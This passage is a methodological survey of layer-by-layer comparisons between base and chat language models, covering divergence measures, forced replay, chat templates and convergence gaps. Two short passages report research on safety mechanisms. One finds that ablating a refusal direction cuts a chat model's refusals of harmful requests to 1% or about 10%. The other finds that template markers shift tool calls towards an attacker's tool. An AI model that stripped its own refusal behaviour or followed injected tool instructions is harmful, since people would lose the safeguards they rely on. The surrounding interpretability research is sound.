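Checking whether both models have the same top token needs no threshold and is easy to explain. In the example, the models agree up to layer 16, although by then they already rank "Sorry" and "Sure" differently. But this measure ignores how close the top tokens' probabilities are. With two tokens, a change from (.51, .49) to (.49, .51) counts as disagreement even though the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, while a change from (.51, .49) to (.99, .01) counts as agreement despite a KL divergence of 0.62 nats from the new distribution to the old.

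Near-ties are probably common in real comparisons. *Nudging* (2024) compared the final outputs of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo base models with those of their chat versions, and found that the top tokens agreed less often the more uncertain the base model was. A falling agreement rate can therefore be partly due to text that is harder to predict.

Belrose and colleagues define a model's prediction depth as the number of layers after which its top token stops changing. Of the four layers in the example, layer 24 is the first at which each model's top token matches its final one. Their prediction depths are therefore equal, even though their convergence gaps at that layer differ (0.69 and 0.22 nats).

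Tracking a token's rank gives more detail, since a token can climb from 5,000th to third place before it becomes the top prediction. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used ranks to compare the models' final outputs. They had a chat model write an answer, then looked up each token's rank in the base model's prediction for the same context. Across 1,000 examples with Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first in the base model and 92.2% ranked in its top three. They call a position "shifted" only if its token ranks below third.

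Rank does not measure probability, however. In the example, "Sorry" is third in the base model at layers 16, 24 and 32, while its probability drops from 0.25 to 0.02. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the position is only "marginal" at layer 32, although the base model would write "Sorry" once in fifty attempts. They avoid this problem by also reporting the token's probability in the base model and the KL divergence. At middle layers, it is also unclear which token to follow. If a refusal can begin with "Sorry", "I" or "Unfortunately", tracking the rank of only one of them may miss it.

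### What counts as a large divergence

A divergence of 0.5 nats is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured many kinds of model pairs on the same 10,000 texts. Each text was about 972 bytes long and came from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text. They recorded the log-probability that each model gave to each text, subtracted the averages for each model and each text, and estimated the KL divergence as half the mean squared difference between two models' values. Dividing by the length of the texts gives bits per byte:

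| Comparison | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version (66 pairs) | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Neighbouring layers, read with the logit lens | 3.0 | 8.1 |

At about four bytes per token, 0.40 bits per byte is 1.1 nats per token, and 3.0 is 8.3 nats. Going by the medians, one layer changes the decoded prediction about seven times as much as fine-tuning changes the final output. Some software counts the embedding as layer 0, so it is easy to misnumber layers by one, and that error could hide the difference between a base model and its chat version.

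Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, changed the output about as much as fine-tuning did. A researcher comparing a base model at full precision with a chat model at 8 bits could easily mistake one effect for the other, so both models should run at the same precision.

These values are only a rough guide. The fine-tuned models weren't all chat models, the texts weren't conversations, and the layer figures from Kishino and colleagues include the early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable. The divergence also varies a great deal between models. Between layers 16 and 17, it was 1.6 bits per byte in Llama 2 7B and 5.7 in Mistral 7B. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter for some models than for others, which is a reason to give a relative threshold as well.

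### What an average over tokens hides

Most published curves are averages over thousands of token positions, which can hide large divergences at a few of them. Suppose that at some layer 98 of 100 positions have a divergence of 0.01 nats and two have 3.5 nats. The mean is about 0.08 nats, the same as if every position diverged by that amount, and well below a threshold of 0.5 nats. Yet whether the answer begins with "Sorry" or "Sure" might depend on the prediction at one of those two positions.

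In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the final next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning (RL), on answers to competition mathematics problems. The JS divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one RL method and more than 98% for a stricter one. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. The rare large differences after RL still mattered, since replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the RL-trained model's choices gradually recovered the gains from training.

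An average can also distort the shape of the curve. If the divergence jumps at a single layer for each position, but that layer differs between positions, the mean rises gently over all of those layers. The models then appear to drift apart gradually, even though they don't do so at any position. It is better to find a divergence point for each position and report the distribution of these points, along with the share of positions that never cross the threshold. The mean should also be reported with the median and a high percentile. In the example above, the median is 0.01 and the 99th percentile is 3.5.

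*Sparse but Critical* uses JS partly because JS remains defined when only the most probable tokens are available, whereas KL becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a token that the first one allows. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but rounding can turn a very small probability into zero. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, got infinite or undefined KL values in the last layers of two models and left them out of their rankings. They point out that this understates the late increase in divergence, since the missing values are the extreme ones. Computing KL from 32-bit log-probabilities usually prevents the problem.

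### Comparing hidden states directly

One can also compare the hidden vectors directly, without the lens. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), measures of outputs and measures of internal states each give only a partial view, and the two can move in opposite directions.

Scott and colleagues gave a single model the same word in two contexts, such as a river bank and a bank that takes deposits. The cosine distance between the hidden vectors, which depends on the angle between them, peaked in the middle layers and then shrank. The KL divergence between the next-token predictions was greatest in the final layers. The two measures may peak at different layers because a few very large entries can dominate the angle. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but if the unembedding responds mainly to the second entry, they favour different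 tokens.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the pattern of similarities among many inputs' hidden vectors in one model matches the pattern in the other, instead of comparing individual vectors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that rotating all of a model's vectors leaves CKA unchanged, however far the cosine similarity falls. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.03 in *The System Prompt Illusion*. A CKA of 1 also doesn't guarantee equal predictions, because a fixed unembedding decodes a rotated vector differently.

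CKA can also miss changes in behaviour when the hidden vectors are averaged over all the tokens of a text before being compared, because a large change at a few tokens would barely register. *PRISM* (2026) averaged them this way and found that reinforcement learning left the CKA curves almost unchanged at every layer, even though benchmark results rose.

Nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar hidden states either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map turns one model's hidden vectors into the other's. In the paper's construction, both models favour the same token for every input but arrange the tokens differently in space. As the unembedding vectors grow longer, each prediction approaches certainty and the KL divergence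 approaches zero, but the hidden vectors remain just as different. Such an extreme case is unlikely for a chat model, which starts from its base model's weights, but a flat divergence curve still doesn't prove that the hidden states are the same.

How much a layer changes is also a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. Under the logit lens, task performance changed mostly in the later layers. They then estimated which components the fine-tuned models relied on for their answers, and checked the estimates by replacing those components' contributions with ones from corrupted inputs. The layers containing most of these components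 overlapped little with the layers that had changed most.

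## Giving both models the same text, with and without the chat template

A layer-by-layer comparison only works if both models are predicting the next token of the same text. If each model generates its own text, the two texts soon differ. In the translation example, after the first token, the base model is predicting what follows "The" and the chat model is predicting what follows "Le", so their predictions would differ even if the two models had identical weights.

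For the layer swaps in "Same Targets, Different Computation", Zhou ran five base-chat pairs on 600 prompts each, always taking the top token, and found a usable disagreement between the two models in 2,982 of the 3,000 cases. The models' answers also differ in length. The main curves in "The Convergence Gap" average over 1,380,081 positions for the Mistral 7B base model and 501,093 for its chat version, so the two averages come from different texts.

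### Forced replay

The solution is to fix the text in advance and give it to both models. Each model runs once over the same list of token IDs, which contains a prompt and an answer. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so this single pass gives, at every position and layer, the prediction the model would have made if it had written the text up to that point itself. In this method, called teacher forcing, the next token always comes from the list, whatever the model predicts.

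The prediction for a token comes from the position before it, so off-by-one errors are easy to make. Jacob and Santiago, who compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in a two-week research sprint, shade each token by the KL divergence between the predictions made just before it. They warn that displays of internal features usually include the token itself. The first answer token needs particular care because its prediction comes from the template's last token when there is a chat template, and from the end of the question when there isn't.

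Replay has an exact relation to free writing. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that two models give to whole answers, and $p$ and $q$ their next-token predictions. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* proves that

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot|x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of their next-token divergences along text sampled from the first model. KL(chat ‖ base) is therefore the natural order for text sampled from the chat model, and KL(base ‖ chat) is the natural order for text sampled from the base model. This relationship covers only final outputs, since text isn't generated from middle layers. It also doesn't hold exactly for text made by always taking the top token.

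The average divergence between two models depends on who wrote the text. Suppose the base model begins its answer with "The" 90% of the time and "Le" 10% of the time, while the chat model uses each half the time. Their predictions for the second token are identical after "The" and diverge by 1 nat after "Le". The average divergence at the second token is then 0.5 nats on text written by the chat model and 0.1 nats on text written by the base model.

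### Who writes the text

Lin and colleagues, *Sparse but Critical* and *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) all run the post-trained model's answers through the base model. These answers are sure to contain the behaviour that post-training added, such as refusals, but they are less typical of the base model than of the post-trained one. *Sparse but Critical* raises this problem for its own comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the base model may have been uncertain partly because the fine-tuned model's answers were unfamiliar to it.

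Text written by the base model has the opposite problem. According to Lin and colleagues, a base model given an instruction may repeat the question, make up further questions, add context, or answer in a way people don't like. Replaying this text inside a chat template makes the chat model continue an answer it would rarely have started. Human-written text favours neither model, though it may contain few of the word choices that post-training changed.

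### Whether to use the chat template

Chat models normally receive their input in a template, but base models may not have learned what its markers mean. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Some base models do come with a template. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) notes that Qwen3-8B-Base has exactly the same template as its chat version, while Seed-OSS-36B-Base has none and must use another model's.

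That study gave both models in each pair exactly the same tokens, a templated prompt followed by the forced start of a tool call. It measured how far a reserved template marker shifted the next-token prediction from the user's tool towards an attacker's. The shift was between 0.33 and 7.82 logits in the chat models, while none of the base models shifted towards the attacker's tool, so the marker had this effect only after post-training.

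For this reason, researchers often give the base model plain text. If the chat model then gets its template, the comparison mixes the effects of training and format, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* acknowledges about its own results. If the chat model gets plain text too, the inputs match, but the chat model wasn't trained for that format.

Using the chat template can change the comparison a good deal. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with and without the template. At every size and in both formats, the chat model agreed with a reference ranking more than the base model did, but the template made the margins of the 3B and 7B chat models much larger. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that 40% of the internal features it classed as present only in the chat model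 fired mainly on template tokens, so removing the template removes the positions where these features are most active.

*LLM DNA* (2025) argues for leaving the template out. It predicts whether two models are related from their responses, and its accuracy was 1–3% higher without templates. However, a method scores higher on this task when it makes related models look alike, and removing the template might do that by hiding real differences caused by post-training.

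*As a Language Model* (2026) uses a better design, testing both base and chat models with and without the template to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. Another option is to show both models a few worked examples in plain text. Lin and colleagues gave base models three examples and a system prompt, and their answers matched or beat those of some chat models. The examples make the base model more likely to continue with an answer, so less of the remaining divergence is due to format.

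### Zhou's audit of the convergence gap

Zhou used replay to check whether the text or the template could explain the larger late convergence gap in chat models. The audit covered four model families and three conditions: the base model with plain text, the chat model with its template, and the chat model with plain text. The chat model wrote one answer per prompt using its template, and Zhou then replayed the same answer tokens in all three conditions. Zhou repeated the audit with answers written by the base model.

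The table shows the chat model's late convergence gap minus the base model's, measured in nats under the logit lens, with bootstrap intervals. The "Matched" rows compare positions where the final predictions were about equally confident.

| Text written by | Positions | Chat model with template | Chat model without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | All | 1.181 (1.153 to 1.211) | 0.549 (0.531 to 0.568) |
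| Chat model | Matched | 0.548 (0.502 to 0.594) | 0.202 (0.158 to 0.247) |
| Base model | All | 0.610 (0.135 to 1.079) | 0.429 (0.155 to 0.639) |
| Base model | Matched | 0.025 (−0.183 to 0.233) | 0.012 (−0.040 to 0.064) |

Leaving out the chat template removes slightly more than half of the difference on chat-written text. Both models then receive the same input, so the remaining 0.549 nats can't come from the input, and 0.202 nats remain after matching. The changed weights therefore delay the chat model's predictions on this text.

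On base-written text, the difference is indistinguishable from zero after matching. However, the groups were matched less closely here, with a largest remaining difference of 0.155 standard deviations on any matched property, compared with 0.061 on chat-written text. This exceeded the limit Zhou had set in advance, and Zhou treats the base-written results only as weak support. With the template, the interval also includes a difference of 0.2 nats, but its upper end is less than half of the 0.548 found on chat-written text. Without the template, the intervals for the two kinds of text don't overlap. Unless the imbalance badly distorts these results, the effect is smaller on base-written text.

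This suggests that the gap depends on the combination of model and text, and that late settling is not a fixed property of chat models. In its abstract, "The Convergence Gap" reports that the effect persists under fixed-history replay, but after matching, this has been shown only for text written by chat models.

One possible reason is that chat-written text contains more of the choices that post-training changed, and the chat model settles late mainly at those. Another is that any model settles later on its own writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base model would then settle later than the chat model on base-written text, by about as much as the chat model does on its own. The matched figures would be near −0.548 and −0.202, well outside the intervals. But it could be part of the explanation. With the template, a model effect of 0.29 nats plus an own-text effect of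 0.26 would give almost exactly the two matched estimates. Giving both models text written by a third party would help to tell these explanations apart.

The audit also doesn't include the base model with the template, so it can't show whether the template would delay predictions in any model. It covers only the convergence gap, and the distance between the two models needs a separate audit because, in the "Le" example, that distance changed fivefold depending on the text's author.

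### How many positions change

In an early replay study of three 7B pairs built on Llama 2 and Mistral, Lin and colleagues found that only 5–7% of the chat model's tokens ranked below third in the base model. These tokens were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here". *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. After SFT, 78.9% of tokens ranked first in the base model and 5.5% ranked below third. After GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found much smaller changes in rank after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

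The share of changed positions doesn't measure how different the models' own answers would be. Even with shares this small, those answers could split on nearly every prompt. If two models agree on 77.7% of tokens, and agreement at each token is independent, they will agree on ten in a row only 8% of the time. Replaying the chat model's answer also helps the base model, because the opening shows it what kind of text to continue. For example, Lin and colleagues found that after "Thank you for asking! The", the Llama 2 base model could answer the question fluently. The probability it gave to the chat model's tokens rose through the answer, sometimes to nearly 1 by the end.

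Changing a few tokens can have a large effect on accuracy. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, *Sparse but Critical* replaced fewer than 4% of the base model's tokens, about 38 per answer, with choices from a version trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from about 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. Replacing about 29 tokens in each of the trained model's answers with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to about 8%.

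The divergences in that study come from truncated distributions, which keep only the most probable tokens that together reach 70% probability. If one model gives a token 0.72 and the other gives it 0.99, both truncated distributions contain only that token, so their JS divergence is zero. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the JS divergence between the full distributions would be 0.09 nats. Truncation can therefore make changes look rarer than they are. *Sparse but Critical* also estimated the full distributions and found that large changes were still rare.

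Some reinforcement learning methods change more. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes one, RLRT, that produces far more high-divergence positions than GRPO. At these positions, RLRT's top choice was over ten times as likely as GRPO's to be a token that the base model had given a probability below 0.001.

The changes are also uneven across the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models was largely concentrated in the first few answer tokens. *Sparse but Critical* also found the largest average divergence at the start, with a smaller rise near the end. But *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, reports that divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones.

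Reasoning models can also keep diverging on mathematics and science problems. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) replayed answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model through much smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model's top token soon differed at only about 20% of positions, but this later rose to about 30%. Most disagreements came at the start of sentences, with words like "wait" and "perhaps". The difference in size complicates this comparison, but it can't explain the whole result, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters disagreed much less.

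### Which positions to score

The simplest choice is to score every answer token, which describes the text as a whole. *Think Outside the Policy* divides each answer into 100 equal parts to show where the changes fall and to make answers of different lengths comparable.

Another approach is to score only the first disagreement. In "Same Targets, Different Computation", Zhou gives both models the same plain prompt and keeps adding their shared top token until their top tokens differ. Both models would have written the same text up to that point, so neither is scored on text that only the other would write. However, this gives at most one position per prompt, and Zhou doesn't consider that position typical. The effect of Zhou's layer swaps was only 56% as large at random later disagreements as at the first.

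Jacob and Santiago chose positions with a high final KL divergence. In a reply the chat model wrote to an inappropriate request, they picked the token "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The token at this position affected the rest of the answer. The base model translated the phrase in question 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71% when it continued from "you".

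Choosing positions by disagreement or high divergence selects on the final prediction. This guarantees that the curve ends with a difference, so a rise towards the last layer is partly built in. Such positions can show where a difference in output first becomes visible, but not how the models compare on typical text. They also leave out early differences that later layers cancel. Plotting the same curve for positions with low final divergence gives a useful comparison.

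### Checklist for a run

1. Save the text as token IDs and feed the same IDs to both models. Converting them to text and back can change where the tokens split.
2. Replay answers from the chat model, the base model and a third party, and report each separately.
3. Run the chat model with and without its template. Include the base model with the template if it can write coherent text in that format.
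4. Score only answer tokens, take each prediction from the position before the token, and report the first answer token separately.
5. Decide which positions to score before looking at the middle layers, and state what share of all positions they make up.
6. For convergence gaps, match positions on final confidence and report how well the matching worked.
7. Compare the base model with itself first. Any divergence above rounding error points to a mistake in the setup.

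## What paired comparisons find on ordinary text and on instructions

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared the layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B with those of its chat version on web text and on instructions. The two models matched at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on instructions.

### Which texts a layer treats as similar

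Wolfram and Schein don't compare the two models' vectors directly. They run 2,048 web texts through a model and record the hidden vector at the last token of each text, after a given layer. For each text, they find the ten others whose vectors have the smallest cosine distance from its own. They repeat this for a layer of the other model and count how many of the ten neighbours are the same. If $N_f(x)$ is the set of ten neighbours of text $x$ under layer $f$, and $D$ is the set of texts, the similarity of layers $f$ and $g$ is

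$$s(f,g) = \frac{1}{10\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D} |N_f(x)\cap N_g(x)|$$

A value of 0.7 means the layers share seven out of ten neighbours on average. If neighbours were picked at random, the layers would share about 0.5% of them (10 in 2,047). Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves their neighbours unchanged, so the measure also works for unrelated models.

Computing it for every pair of layers gives a grid, the affinity matrix. If layers match best at corresponding depths, the high values lie along the diagonal. On web text, Wolfram and Schein found such a diagonal for every pair among 24 models, including models from different companies. For one article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. A diagonal is therefore expected between a base model and its chat version,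 and the informative part is where it fades.

In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the similarity between the base and chat models faded in the later layers on IFEval, a set of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. Wolfram and Schein show this in a heat map but don't say at which layer the decline begins. They suggest that early layers may do work both models need, such as parsing the input, while later layers do the work that instruction tuning is meant to change. Alternatively, Google may have trained only the later layers during instruction tuning.

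It seems unlikely that Google trained only the later layers. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the same two models at layer 15 and found tokens for which the vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. If Google had frozen everything up to that layer, the vectors would be identical. Subtracting one model's published weights from the other's would show which layers changed.

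The explanation by function fits better, but measuring only at the last token could account for part of the result. Both models continue a web text, but after an instruction the chat model starts an answer, while the base model may add another sentence to the request. The comparison therefore measures instructions at a point where the two models are likely to differ, and it covers only one pair of models.

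On random strings of characters, early and late layers of different models agreed well because they grouped the strings by their last few characters. High similarity between two early layers may therefore mean only that both respond to the same ending.

### How far the hidden vectors move

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, to versions whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, the CKA between the base and SFT models stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Cosine similarity also fell in the late layers. The distance between the two models' average vectors was below 1 through most of the network and reached more than 12 in the last five layers.

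That last figure probably exaggerates the change. In both models the hidden vectors grow much longer in about the last fifth of the layers, and two long vectors are further apart than two short ones at the same angle. CKA and cosine similarity ignore overall length and still show a late change, so the change is real, but a CKA of 0.94 means the two models' representations remain similar. That CKA was computed from vectors averaged over all the tokens of a text, which can hide large changes at a few of them.

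Zhao, Gong and colleagues also used each layer's output directly to predict the next token. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it then rose above 60% before falling to 52% at the last layer. Direct readout is therefore useful for this model only in about the last 14 layers. If the base and SFT models' decoded predictions agree at layer 30, that is weak evidence that the models will end up predicting the same token, because both decoded predictions are poor.

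When Zhao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B on a separate task, the attention weights changed at every depth, with the change rising from about 0.05 in early layers to just over 0.10 in the last. They suggest this is because the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output. The roughly twofold increase is fairly mild, and the measurement leaves out the MLP weights.

The layers that change most are not the best ones to train alone. Training small add-on matrices in only the second fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for training them in all layers. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

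*Feature Drift* gives a different picture of depth. Galichin and colleagues ran six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and their chat versions on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining-like text. They counted the tokens whose two vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9:

| Approximate depth | Tokens below 0.9 (median of six pairs) |
|---|---|
| 35% | 13.0% |
| 55% | 17.1% |
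| 75% | 12.7% |

These results don't suggest that the differences are concentrated in late layers. On ordinary text, about one token in eight already differs noticeably a third of the way through the layers. But Galichin and colleagues tested no layer beyond about 82% of the depth in any model, and the drop in OLMo 2 32B began at 88%. Both results are consistent with post-training changing the hidden states moderately at most depths and much more near the output. Li and colleagues' results on task fine-tunes also fit this pattern. They compared hidden states directly, without a readout, and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Changes in attention patterns, however, varied by task and model.

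Ordinary text does not always produce the smaller difference. *PRISM* compares base models with versions that have gone through mid-training, which is further training on selected data before post-training. Llama 3.1 changed most on web text, not on mathematics problems. Granite 3.3 changed most at the output layer on mathematics, and Nemotron-H changed over a broad range of later middle layers.

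### Old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues tested whether the changed vectors contain anything new. They trained sparse autoencoders on the base models. These small networks learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each hidden vector from a few of them. The dictionary had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active for any token. The autoencoders also rebuilt the chat models' vectors reasonably well, with 7–8% worse reconstruction in total. About 5 points of that came from moving to conversational text and only 2–3 from switching to the chat model. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any loss, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in its base training.

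Galichin and colleagues then looked only at the tokens with a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share between about 18 and 67. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift.

Part of their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The dictionary's error in rebuilding a chat vector was 0.3–0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base vectors, so the dictionary captured something specific to the chat model. But they had already selected tokens for which that distance is large. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance is a fifth of the squared length, and a dictionary doesn't have to be very accurate to have a smaller error than that.

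Their experiment on refusals is more persuasive. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the chat model's 64 features to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this direction from the chat model lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. The same procedure with the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%. The chat model received prompts in its template and the base model in a plain format, so training alone may not explain the different lists. Still, features that matter for the chat model's answer were already active 58% of the way through its layers.

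### The three segments of Llama 2

*Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024), an older study, is often cited in support of a late split. It divides the 32 layers of an instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B into shared layers (1–9), transition layers (10–15) and refinement layers (16–32). "Shared" means shared between tasks, though it is easily misread as shared between the base and the tuned model.

In one study, researchers trained a single model on more than 60 language tasks and a separate specialist model on each task. They then used CKA at the last token of the instruction to measure how closely each layer of the multi-task model resembled the same layer of each specialist. They compared the untuned Llama 2 with the specialists in the same way.

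The untuned model closely resembled the specialists in the early layers, then progressively less. In layers 1–9, the multi-task model resembled the specialists less than the untuned model did on many tasks. In layers 10–15, it became very similar to all of them, and it stayed fairly similar to the end. In the transition layers, its hidden states also began to take more dimensions to describe than the untuned model's.

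These results point to a substantial change by layer 10, less than a third of the way up. They also hint at earlier change, since training on many tasks moved the early layers away from the specialists, while training on one task barely moved them. But Zhao, Ziser and Cohen did their own training, with small add-on matrices and academic tasks, instead of using Meta's chat model, and they didn't decode any predictions. Zhou notes that the refinement layers overlap with the range where chat models settle late and calls the overlap suggestive, which seems about right.

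### What happens to stored facts and to refusal

If post-training mainly changes how a model responds, the model should still recall facts in much the same way. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by exchanging hidden vectors between pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France".

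The model sees four worked examples, then labels a statement TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues ran the model on a false statement but replaced the vector at one layer and token position with the corresponding vector from the true statement. If this made TRUE more likely relative to FALSE, the vector at that layer and position carried information about the fact. They repeated the test at every layer and position to produce a map. For Llama, the base and chat models' maps correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements.

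The maps agree in their main peaks, but perhaps less closely than those correlations suggest. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1, which removes small differences. Even so, on two of the seven sets, the largest difference at a single place was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Vectors moved from the base model to the post-trained model almost always worked, but vectors moved the other way often failed. The post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's representation of a fact, and it has also developed representations that the base model can't use.

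The direction that separates true from false statements also persisted after post-training. On statements about cities, a classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the chat model's vectors with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one built from the chat model.

Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each Llama model as the difference between its average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. They then removed each direction from the chat model on harmful requests and added it on harmless ones:

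| Direction taken from | Refusals of harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No direction (unmodified chat model) | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT-only model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model. Adding it to the SFT-only model raised refusals of harmless requests to 85%, but removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99%. The base model's direction also had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT-only and chat models. The SFT-only model's direction, however, largely worked on the chat model. Much of the change therefore seems to come with SFT.

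### Chat models settle on a prediction later

All of these studies compare or manipulate hidden states. The largest study of decoded predictions is Zhou's "The Convergence Gap", which covers six pairs of base and chat models: Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. The models have between 27 and 36 layers. Zhou gave each chat model its own template and each base model plain text, and measured the convergence gap at every layer.

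In all six pairs, the chat model stayed further from its final prediction later into the network. Zhou then tried to remove the effect with several controls:

| Measurement | Chat minus base | Interval | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late gap, logit lens, final confidence matched | 0.425 nats | 0.356 to 0.493 | Greater final confidence; bias in a trained lens |
| Late gap, tuned lens, final confidence matched | 0.762 nats | 0.709 to 0.814 | Greater final confidence; drifting coordinates |
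| JS divergence between neighbouring layers | 0.052 | 0.048 to 0.057 | Dependence on the final prediction as a reference |
| Changes of top token still to come | 0.203 | 0.190 to 0.215 | The same dependence, and mere sharpening |

A gap of 0.425 nats means that the typical ratio between a token's probability at a late layer and its final probability is about 1.5 times as large in the chat model as in the base model. With the tuned lens, the ratio is about 2.1 times as large.

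Zhou's matching on final confidence worked well, as no matched property differed between the groups by more than 0.057 standard deviations. It kept at least 79.6% of positions in every case. The result may not hold for the positions it dropped, which presumably include some where one model was unusually confident.

Using both the tuned lens and the logit lens guards against the weaknesses of each, because the result would be false only if the tuned lens fit base models better and the logit lens also misread chat models more.

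The remaining two measurements don't use the final prediction, but final confidence can still affect the JS divergence. Suppose both models give two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at the second-to-last layer. The base model ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and the chat model at 0.95 and 0.05. The JS divergence of the last step is then 0.006 nats for the base model and 0.097 for the chat model, although the top token stays the same in both. Such sharpening doesn't affect the count of top-token changes, which makes that count the most convincing of the controls. The chat models have about one extra late change for every five positions.

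A gap could also arise because the two models read different text. The template audit found that the gap persists when both models read the same chat-written text, but does not clearly persist when both read the same base-written text.

### Settling late and splitting late

Zhou's result is solid for these six pairs, but it concerns when each model reaches *its own* final prediction, so it doesn't show that the chat model stays close to the base model until the late layers.

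A 32-layer base model might settle on "The" at layer 20. One possible chat version makes exactly the same predictions as the base model through layer 27, then switches to "Sorry" at layer 28. Another predicts "I" from layer 6, "Unfortunately" from layer 18 and "Sorry" from layer 28. Both chat versions settle at layer 28, eight layers after the base model, but the first diverges from the base model at layer 28 and the second at layer 6.

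Inferring late settling from a late split is more reliable than the reverse. If the two models agree up to layer 27, the base model has already settled, and the chat model ends on a different token, then the chat model must settle after layer 27. Finding late settling therefore makes a late split somewhat more plausible, but an early split followed by further changes would also produce it. Zhou's averages also include the many positions where both models end on the same token, and a delay there might be unrelated to any difference in their outputs.

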